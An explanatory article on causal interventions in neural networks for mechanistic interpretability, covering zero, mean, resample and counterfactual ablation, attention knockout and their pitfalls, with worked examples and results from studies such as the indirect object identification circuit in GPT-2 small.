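# Knockout, Zero Ablation, Noise and Restoration as Causal Tests of Neural Network Components

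## What it means to intervene on a component of a neural network

Researchers use ablation and restoration experiments to find out what a part of a trained neural network does. They change the part's output while the network is running and look at how the final output changes. In ablation, they may set the part's output to zero, replace it with another value, or add random noise to it. In restoration, they first damage the whole run, usually by altering the input, and then put one part's normal output back. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how neural networks behave by the calculations inside them.

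A neural network computes its output with ordinary arithmetic. Training sets a large collection of numbers, called weights, and each run from input to output, called a forward pass, combines the input with those weights layer by layer. A component is any part of the network whose output a researcher can overwrite: a neuron, a block of neurons, a whole layer, or a direction in the space of possible outputs. A component's activation is the number or vector it outputs on a given input. These experiments change the activations, which vary from one input to the next, and not the weights, which stay the same.

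### Inside a transformer

Most of the language experiments use transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding, to which it adds a vector for the token's position. From then on each position in the text has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it:

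```
token and position vectors
        |
residual stream --> normalise --> attention heads --> add result to stream
        |
residual stream --> normalise --> MLP block --------> add result to stream
        |
   (same two steps in every further layer)
        |
   normalise --> unembedding --> logits --> probabilities of the next token
```

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it.

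Attention heads move information between positions. At the last word of the prompt, a head compares a vector computed there, the query, with vectors computed at every position so far, the keys. It turns the matches into weights that add up to one and uses them to average what it reads at those positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of a head at position $i$ as

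$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies from $x_j$ and in what form. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up.

An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to a vector that fits the stream. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the block's neurons. With normalisation left out, a layer therefore does this:

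$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Since everything passes through the stream, a change to one component's output can reach later components only by changing the sum they read. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition: the residual stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions. But the model normalises the stream before each component reads it, by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Because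 the standard deviation depends on the whole sum, removing one large contribution somewhat changes the scale at which every later component reads all the others, including those unrelated to it.

### Overwriting one activation

To intervene on a component, a researcher runs the model up to that component, replaces the component's activation with another value, and computes the rest of the forward pass as usual. Ferrando and colleagues use the notation of causal inference to write the result as $f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f^c(x) = \tilde h))$, which is the output of model $f$ on input $x$ when the output of component $c$ is set to $\tilde h$. The intervention does not change the weights, so it does not affect later runs.

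An ordinary intervention lets the later steps run on, so it measures a component's total effect, which is its direct effect on the output plus its effect through other components. Suppose component A outputs 2 on some input, and component B reads A and outputs three times the amount by which A exceeds 1, or 0 if A is below 1. The final output is A plus B, or 2 + 3 = 5. Setting A to 0 also brings B down to 0, so the output falls by 5, although A contributed only 2 directly.

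*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) models a network as a structural causal model, a list of equations that each compute one quantity from earlier ones. Setting a neuron to zero replaces its equation with a constant. An experimenter must choose which equation to replace, which constant to use, and which inputs to run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes these choices in its definition of a circuit, a subset of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of some behaviour. A claim about a circuit describes what happens "under specified interventions", so it has no definite content unless those interventions are given.

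### Why watching is not enough

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sorts the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. A common observational tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about the property, but the model may not use it. *The Hittite problem* (Arora) gives an extreme case, in which a model represents each word only by its own slot in a long list. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn which words are nouns by memorising the answer for each slot, but its success would show nothing about how the model treats nouns.

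Attention weights are easy to draw, but they similarly disappointed researchers who had read them as a record of what a model relied on. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount two findings from 2019 that undermined this reading. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could yield the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended tokens often changed little.

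An experiment on image classifiers put a number on the gap. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond most selectively to one class of image are also the ones the network most needs. For each unit they took its average activation on its favourite class, $\mu_{max}$, and on all other classes, $\mu_{-max}$, and computed

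$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

which runs from 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything to 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. Then they held each unit at zero and recorded the damage. In a small network for handwritten digits the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to nothing. In convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428: the selective units tended to matter less. The index has a blind spot, as Morcos and colleagues point out, since a unit with a little information about every class scores low on it. They repeated the analysis with a measure of information that does not have this fault and got similar results. A unit that looks like a "cat detector" may well detect cats, then, and the network may still classify cats about as well without it.

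### Lesions, knockouts and the first ablations

The reasoning is much older than neural networks. Neuroscientists have long disabled or destroyed regions of animals' brains to see which behaviours are impaired. If a behaviour is impaired, they infer that the region is involved in producing it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats ablation in neural networks as the direct counterpart of these lesion studies. Geneticists similarly disable a gene and compare the resulting animal with unmodified ones, which is where the word "knockout" comes from. Optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off briefly, is a closer parallel. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to replacing activations in language models, because both methods let researchers move from correlation to causation.

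An experimenter can rerun an artificial network exactly, which is not possible with a brain or an organism. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the consequences: recordings have no noise, the neurons stay the same from day to day, and researchers at other institutions can study the identical network, whereas brains differ from one another and their neurons change over time. A geneticist has to compare two groups of mice and hope that they are alike in everything else, but a network researcher can run the same input with and without the intervention, and the difference between the two runs is the exact effect on that input. Chance comes in through the choice of inputs to average over and through the replacement value when that is random.

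In machine learning, the word "ablation" has a second meaning, which causes some confusion. Engineers who propose a new design often report an "ablation study" in which they leave out one feature to show that it contributes. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes these studies, which justify a design, from ablation in the neuroscientist's sense, which aims to learn how a trained network works.

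Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, modelled their work on brain ablation. They trained a very small network, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, to recognise handwritten digits, and it classified 94.6% of the test images correctly. They then removed units one at a time by setting their incoming weights to zero. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and left the network unable to recognise most of the 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing another lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Removing a third lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but made the network better at recognising 5s. When they removed units in pairs, accuracy fell by more than the sum of the drops from removing each unit alone, which they took as a sign that some units duplicate each other's function.

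Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the method to attention heads. They multiplied each head's output by 1 or 0, turning off one head at a time. One of their models translated English into French and scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Of the 96 heads in its encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence, only eight changed the score by a statistically significant amount when switched off, and switching off four of those eight improved it. (At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about one such result in 96 tests.) They concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model", a qualification that matters because each test removed a single head and left all the others working. When they instead kept only the best head in the last layer of attention between the two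 halves of the model, the score fell by 13.56 points.

### A standard test case: Mary, John and the drink

These early studies scored whole tasks, such as translation or digit recognition, that mix many abilities. Later work has preferred narrow behaviours with one clear right answer. The best known is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. This model, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. An IOI prompt mentions two people, repeats one of them, and stops where the other's name should come. For example, "Mary", the indirect object, is the right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and things.

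A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 heads do something like this, and they sorted those heads into seven classes.

| Class of heads | Where it acts | Where it looks | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | first "John" | Copy information about "John" one place along |
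| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal, by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | last word | second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | last word | "Mary" | Copy the name and so raise its logit |
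| Negative name mover heads | last word | "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover heads | last word | varies | Copy the name when the name movers are knocked out |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. A head's label gives its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero. The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

Some evidence for this account comes from observing the model's behaviour without intervening on its components. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompts, the share of cases in which the model preferred John rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%.

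The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, which is easy to score, because the templates vary in controlled ways, and because results can be compared with an existing account of the mechanism. Because the task is popular, much of what researchers believe about ablation comes from studying one small model and one kind of sentence.

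### Measuring the effect

An intervention changes tens of thousands of logits at once, and the experimenter has to reduce them to a number. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model gives the right answer. Probability is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, and log-probability is the logarithm of that. Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, in this case "Mary" minus "John". Two further measures do without a chosen wrong answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens before the intervention, $P$, with the one after it, $Q$:

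$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The loss gap is the increase in the model's average loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative log-probability of the actual next token.

The measures can make the same model look quite different. On the IOI prompts of Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small ranks Mary above John 99.3% of the time, gives Mary an average probability of only 49%, and has a mean logit difference of 3.56. A logit difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John, but much of the remaining probability goes to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on its own IOI prompts. This is consistent with the 99.3% figure, because ranking the correct name above the other name is easier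 than ranking it above every other word.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most where measures disagree. Components add to the residual stream, and the logits are nearly a linear function of the stream, so a component that adds 1 to the logit difference adds about 1 regardless of what the other components add. Probability is less consistent, since the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise it by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy stays the same until an answer changes, then jumps. But the logit difference can rise just because the wrong answer's logit fell, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately as well. Any of these measures can also saturate, meaning it is so near its limit that a real effect hardly shows.

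With a measure $m$ chosen, the effect of an intervention is the performance after it minus the performance before it, averaged over a set of inputs:

$$\text{effect} = m(\text{after}) - m(\text{before})$$

A negative effect means harm for accuracy, probability and logit difference, while a positive effect means harm for loss. KL divergence already compares the two runs, so there is nothing to subtract. In a restoration experiment, "before" refers to the damaged run, and the effect of interest is recovery.

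Researchers usually describe the results in terms of necessity and sufficiency. In these experiments, a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the component loses its normal activation in an otherwise normal run. It is sufficient if restoring its normal activation alone revives the behaviour in a run that would otherwise fail. Heimersheim and Nanda use the fuller phrases "necessary to maintain" and "sufficient to restore", and warn that neither implies the other. The fuller phrases are safer because a name mover head that is sufficient to restore the answer "Mary" could not produce it alone. The model also needs the embeddings, the normalisation and the unembedding to produce that answer.

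## Setting a component's output to zero

The early ablation studies by Morcos, Meyes, Michel and their colleagues all switched parts of a network off by setting something to zero. Zero needs no preparation: no second input, no average, no random numbers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, write the intervention as $\mathrm{do}(S \leftarrow 0)$ for a set $S$ of components, and take the token that the model then ranks highest as its answer. Since components add their outputs to the residual stream, zeroing one mostly amounts to leaving a term out of a sum:

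| Component | Normal computation | After zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron $k$ | $m = \sum_j a_j w_j + b$ | $m = \sum_{j \neq k} a_j w_j + b$ |
| Attention head $k$ | $x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x)$ | $x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h \neq k} \text{head}_h(x)$ |
| MLP block | $x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$ | $x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}}$ |
| Whole layer | $x^{\text{next}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x) + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$ | $x^{\text{next}} = x$ |
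| Direction $u$ | $x$ | $x - (x \cdot u)\,u$ |

Here $m$ is the output of an MLP block, $a_j$ is the activation of its neuron $j$, $w_j$ is the vector that $a_j$ multiplies before the product is added to the stream, $b$ is a constant bias vector, and $u$ is a vector of length one.

To zero a neuron, researchers replace the output of its non-linear function with zero before the block's second matrix maps it into the residual stream. Meyes and colleagues instead set the neuron's incoming weights to zero, which is guaranteed to give the same result only if the neuron's own bias is also set to zero. Otherwise the neuron may still output a constant. Zeroing every neuron in an MLP block also differs slightly from zeroing the block, because only the latter removes the block's output bias $b$. Zeroing a layer means zeroing what the layer adds to the stream, since zeroing the stream itself would also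 erase everything that earlier layers wrote.

A direction has no output of its own to set to zero, so the experimenter removes it by subtracting a projection. If $u$ is a unit vector along the direction, $x \cdot u$ measures how far the vector $x$ points along $u$, and subtracting $(x \cdot u)u$ from $x$ leaves a vector with no component along $u$. For example, if $x = (3, 1)$ and $u$ points along $(1, 1)$, the projection is $(2, 2)$ and the remainder is $(1, -1)$. To remove several perpendicular directions, the experimenter subtracts each projection in turn. A later component can write a direction back into the residual stream, so keeping it out requires repeating the subtraction after every layer.

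Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used this method on tiny transformers trained to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate nesting depth from the residual stream (the correlation with the true depth was 0.67 in the harder versions of the task), but removing the directions the probe used did not lower accuracy. This fits the earlier warning that a probe can find information the model does not use. But intervening on the queries and keys showed that the same directions help determine where the model attends. The null result therefore applies only to the place where they removed the directions.

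### Zeroing one head and not a mixture of heads

The formula for a head is simple, but the usual software never stores the separate terms $\text{head}_h(x)$. Each head first produces a short vector $z_h$, its weighted average of what it reads. The software then places these short vectors side by side and multiplies the result by one large matrix, the output projection. With two heads, and the matrix divided into four blocks, this gives

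$$\begin{bmatrix} z_1 & z_2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ C & D \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} z_1 A + z_2 C & \; z_1 B + z_2 D \end{bmatrix}$$

Head 1 contributes $[\,z_1A \;\; z_1B\,]$ and head 2 contributes $[\,z_2C \;\; z_2D\,]$, so each head writes across the full width of the stream. Setting $z_1$ to zero before the multiplication leaves exactly head 2's contribution:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & z_2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ C & D \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} z_2 C & z_2 D \end{bmatrix}$$

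Zeroing the first half of the output after the multiplication leaves $[\,0 \;\; z_1B + z_2D\,]$, which is neither head's contribution. Suppose $z_1 = 2$, $z_2 = 3$, $A = 1$, $B = 4$, $C = 5$ and $D = 1$. The layer's output is $(17, 11)$, of which head 1 wrote $(2, 8)$ and head 2 wrote $(15, 3)$. The correct ablation of head 1 gives $(15, 3)$. Zeroing the first half of the output instead gives $(0, 11)$, because it deletes the 15 that head 2 wrote and keeps the 8 that head 1 wrote.

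The mistake is easy to make because the output of the attention layer is the most convenient place to attach a hook, a small function that changes an activation during the run. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found it while auditing an existing program. On a simple copying task, the mistaken version identified entirely different heads from the correct version. Huang recommends attaching the hook to the input of the output projection and testing it before running any experiment. The test checks that the chosen head's slice is zero there, that every other number is unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

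### Cutting the link between two positions

Zeroing a head stops it from moving anything. Often the question is narrower: does information pass from one particular position to another? Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed a test for this called attention knockout. Before the softmax turns attention scores into weights, a transformer adds a mask to them. The mask is normally minus infinity for every later position, which gives those positions a weight of zero and prevents the model from looking ahead. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$, Geva and colleagues set one more entry of the mask to minus infinity, in every head of the layer:

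$$M_{rc} = -\infty$$

The remaining weights must still add up to one, so each grows by a factor of $1/(1 - a_{rc})$, where $a_{rc}$ is the blocked link's original weight. For example, blocking the first link changes weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Other ways of cutting the same link have different side effects. In the table below, the head reads the numbers 10, 2 and 4 from three positions, and the scores before the softmax are $\ln 5$, $\ln 3$ and $\ln 2$.

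| Change to the first link | Weights | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Score set to minus infinity before the softmax | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Weight set to zero after the softmax | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Key and value at the first position set to zero | 0.17, 0.5, 0.33 | 2.3 |
| Score set to zero before the softmax | 0.17, 0.5, 0.33 | 4.0 |

Zeroing the weight after the softmax removes what the link contributed, $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, but leaves weights that add up to 0.5, which never happens in a normal run. The mask keeps the output a proper average but makes the head read more from every other position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) zeroes the keys and values of the tokens that make a model change language, so the blocked position still gets a share of the attention but passes nothing on. Zeroing the score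 before the softmax, as in the last row, is not a knockout, because a score of zero still gets some weight. Sharma and colleagues describe their intervention both as zeroing the score before the softmax and as masking, but only a true mask would cut the link.

Geva and colleagues used knockout to study how GPT-2 (the 48-layer version) and GPT-J, a 28-layer model, complete factual statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". For each model, they took about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly, blocked the last position from reading either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, and measured the change in the probability of the answer. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. So the last position seems to collect the relation ("is owned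 by") first and the subject afterwards.

Geva and colleagues next used plain zero ablation to find where the information about the subject comes from. At the last token of the subject's name, they zeroed the output of either the attention layers or the MLP blocks over ten consecutive layers. They then took the 50 vocabulary items to which the vector at that position gives the highest scores, and measured the share that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing early MLP blocks reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. They concluded that early MLP blocks gather facts about the subject and that attention heads in the upper layers then pick out the right one. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) narrowed this claim by finding that in models based on Qwen, the early attention layers contribute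 more at that position than the MLP blocks do.

Information can get around a blocked link. If the link from the subject to the last position is blocked only at layer 20, the information may already have reached the last position at layer 19, so Geva and colleagues blocked windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. *VLA-Trace* (2026) uses windows for the same reason in models that control robots from images and instructions. Information can also travel through a third position, which a wider window does not prevent.

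Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, studied why Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, does worse when the question comes before the image than when it comes after. On 250 yes-or-no items, they blocked the answer position from reading the question at all 36 layers. With the question last, accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.532. With the question first, blocking the question did not reduce accuracy, but blocking the image lowered it by 0.096. Blocking an equally long stretch of random text changed accuracy by at most 0.008 in either order. They inferred that the model hardly reads the question at answer time if an image comes between the question and the answer.

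Blocking the answer position from reading the question directly lowered the model's score by 0.056. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the knockout removed nearly two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. Abhinandan and colleagues explain that the rest remains because the answer position can still read the tokens between the question and the answer, which have already read the question, so the knockout measures only direct reading.

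In the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues, masking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while masking a random link cut it by 0.014. These models have two layers with one head each, so information has few other routes. Masking the link probably also does damage by increasing the other weights. The link normally carries at least 98% of the attention, so masking it multiplies the weights on the wrong brackets by at least 50. The model loses the right bracket and also receives the wrong ones at full strength. A random link carries almost no weight, so masking it has neither effect, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributes to the drop in accuracy.

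### Why zero is not a neutral value

Zero looks like the absence of a signal, but, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes, a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Any component's activation divides into its average over many inputs and the part that varies:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Only $\delta(x)$, the part of the output that varies with the input, can carry information about the input. Zeroing removes it as intended, but also removes the constant part $\mu$, which was present throughout training and which later layers may depend on. Suppose a component always outputs 9, 10 or 11, and a later component that every task depends on works only when it receives more than 5. Fixing the first component's output at 10 would remove all its information and leave the later component working. Setting it to 0 stops the later component from working, so performance collapses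 for a reason unrelated to the information the first component carried.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) describes an extreme case in LLaMA2-7B. For a short prompt, the residual stream at a given layer contains about 40,000 activations, up to four of which are enormous. The largest averages about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median activation is 0.2. Setting the enormous activations to zero at the layer where they first appear reduced average accuracy on five sets of questions from 69% to 37% and raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 5.47 to infinity. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Fixing the enormous ones at their averages did no harm either, so they carry almost no information about the text, even though the model needs them.

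Models vary in how much they rely on such constants. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of models. Zeroing raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B from 7.26 to about 18,441, but that of Gemma-3-12B only from 5.49 to 5.52. They found no clear sign that would show in advance which kind a model is.

The structure of an attention head can lead it to output a constant. Its attention weights must add up to one, so it has to average over some tokens even when it has nothing useful to move. Sun and colleagues found that after the first few layers, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, and that what the heads copy from those tokens acts as a fixed bias.

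In GPT-2 and some later models, part of the constant is only a matter of bookkeeping. Each head adds a bias $b_V$ to every vector before averaging. Because the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one, the bias comes out of the average unchanged:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O + b_V W_O$$

A programmer can delete $b_V$ from the head and add $b_V W_O$ to the layer's general bias without changing the model's output on any input. Some interpretability software does this when it loads a model. Zeroing the head removes $b_V W_O$ from the original model but leaves it in place in the modified one. Zero ablation can therefore give different results for two networks that behave identically, because its effect depends on where the bias is stored.

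When zeroing a component makes a model's performance collapse, the experimenter often cannot tell what the model lost. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed small groups of heads in models trained to reason step by step. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing heads selected using reasoning problems lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question. Zeroing heads selected using trivia questions lowered the scores on the AIME and all three other tests to zero. These trivia heads probably don't do the mathematics themselves but supply something the model needs for any task, which could be a constant or information. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the trivia heads raised the AIME score from 40% to 50%.

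Many heads can be zeroed with little harm to the model. Kadem and Zheng recount that Michel and colleagues found this in BERT, an early Google language model, and in their translation model. Even for heads that do matter, the choice of replacement constant may be unimportant. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar losses in Llama-3.1-8B whether it replaced the outputs of the five heads most important for arithmetic problems with zeros or with their averages.

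Zeroing can also make the result look too good. The negative name mover heads in the IOI task lower the logit of the right name, so zeroing them raises it. *Through the Looking Glass* describes the same effect when an experimenter zeroes everything outside a proposed circuit. This also removes the components that lower the right answer's logit, so that logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

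### What zero is good for

Setting a component's output to zero is appropriate when the goal is to remove the component. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) wanted to cut GPT-2 small down to the parts that one task needs. Zeroing a component's output is equivalent to deleting the component, so its weights can be removed too. Each attention head has $4 \times 768 \times 64$, or 196,608, of them. If the smaller network can still perform the task, the task does not require the component.

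Setting a component's output to zero tests whether the rest of the network can produce the behaviour without any contribution from that component. Replacing the output with an average doesn't fully test this, because the average may itself contribute to the behaviour. For example, a head's average output over IOI prompts keeps whatever the head contributes to every prompt, such as a general push towards names, while zeroing removes that push too. If the behaviour survives zeroing, this is therefore good evidence that the model, as it stands, can manage without the component, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the component does anything specific to the task.

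Park and colleagues defend their use of zero on similar grounds. They call it a "head-removal sensitivity test" and accept that other replacement values are often better for working out a mechanism on a narrow set of prompts. Zero also makes comparison across tasks easier because it doesn't require reference inputs, which would differ from task to task. Li and Subramani used it across six tasks and five models, then repeated their experiments with averages instead of zero and reached the same conclusions.

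The other argument for zero comes from dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Related methods skip whole layers at random. Zeros are not off-distribution for a network trained in this way. The argument does not apply to models trained without dropout, such as the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied in *The Hydra Effect*. They used activations from other prompts as replacements. Even when a model is trained with dropout, only dropping whole heads or layers prepares it for losing one. Ordinary dropout zeros each number independently, so with a drop probability of 0.1, all 64 numbers in a head's vector are zero together with a probability of $10^{-64}$.

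## Replacing a component's output with an average, a sample or a fitted constant

Zeroing a component removes the constant part of its output along with the part that varies with the input. To remove only the varying part, an experimenter has to replace the output with another value, such as an average, a sample or a fitted constant. Each of these preserves different properties of the original output.

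Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half. The next step subtracts 5, which gives a signal of −1 or +1, and this signal is the model's output. If an experimenter replaces the 4 or 6 with a value $c$, the output becomes $c - 5$. Take the squared difference from the intact model's output as the damage and average it over both kinds of input:

$$g(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}(c-4)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(c-6)^2 = (c-5)^2 + 1$$

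Zero ablation increases the loss by $25 + 1 = 26$. The 1 comes from losing the information about which kind of input the model received. The 25 comes from moving the component's constant part from 5 to 0, which gives the model a signal of −5, five times as strong as any normal signal.

### What each replacement keeps

Let $a(x)$ be the component's activation on input $x$, and let $X'$ be an input drawn at random from a reference set, independently of $x$. $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, and $M(x, v)$ is its output when the component's activation is set to $v$. $L$ is a loss that compares the two outputs.

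| Ablation | Replacement for $a(x)$ | What the replacement keeps | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing | 26 |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[a(X')]$ | What is constant across the reference inputs | 1 |
| Resample | $a(X')$ | The same constant, plus the particulars of an unrelated input | 2 |
| Counterfactual | $a(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an altered copy of $x$ | What $x$ shares with its altered copy | 4, if the copy always gives the other value |
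| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_v \mathbb{E}_X[L(M(X,v), M(X))]$ | A constant chosen to do the least harm | 1 |

Mean ablation favors one answer if its reference set does. If 80% of the reference inputs give 6 and the rest give 4, the average is 5.6, which is 0.6 above the midpoint and so weakly signals one of the two answers. With text, researchers usually average each position separately, which causes a problem when prompts vary in length. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, averaged over 20,000 IOI prompts of varying length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the average would come from that prompt alone, so replacing the component's output with it would remove no information. They therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

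For resample ablation, the experimenter runs the model on another input and copies the component's activation into the original run. In the example, half of the draws match the original value and add no error, while the other half reverse the signal and add an error of 4, so the average is 2. McGrath and colleagues consider this probably the most principled choice, because every replacement is an activation that the network produces, with any unusual features intact.

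Counterfactual ablation copies a component's output from a second input, which the experimenter builds to match the original except in the feature being studied. Wang, Variengien and colleagues replaced the names in IOI prompts with random distinct ones, which kept the rest of the sentence and its length but removed the repeated name. They then averaged activations over many such prompts, a variant that Li and Janson call counterfactual mean ablation. Terminology varies between papers, and Li and Subramani also use "resample ablation" for copying from a paired, altered input.

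Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They take two inputs that differ only in the answer, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If $m$ is the midpoint of the component's two activations and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the original's, a replacement $v$ delivers a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

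A dose of +1 leaves the component at its normal value, −1 gives it the partner's value, and 0 puts it halfway between. In the 4-or-6 example, mean ablation gives a dose of 0, and resampling gives +1 or −1 at random. Zero ablation gives +5 on inputs where the component outputs 4 and −5 on inputs where it outputs 6, so it exaggerates the signal in the first case and reverses it in the second.

Ahmad and colleagues measured these doses for the neurons that matter most when four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true. Mean ablation was neutral on average but not for every pair. When a neuron's two activations were close together, even a small distance from the midpoint was a large dose. The largest dose was 5.1. Mean ablation therefore does not apply the same intervention to every input, even though the replacement value is the same.

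### Averaging activations and averaging effects

Mean and resample ablation both average over the reference set, but as McGrath and colleagues point out, mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling inserts many different activations and averages their effects. If the rest of the model is linear, the loss is squared error and the component's output has variance $\sigma^2$, mean ablation raises the average loss by $\sigma^2$. Resampling raises it by $2\sigma^2$, because the original and the replacement both vary. These are the 1 and the 2 in the example.

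Resampling also needs many draws. In the example, each draw gives a value of 0 or 4, so an average over 15 draws has a standard error of about 0.5 around the true value of 2. McGrath and colleagues used activations from 15 other prompts for each ablation. They found that on average these ablations removed a layer's direct effect almost completely, although single draws varied a good deal.

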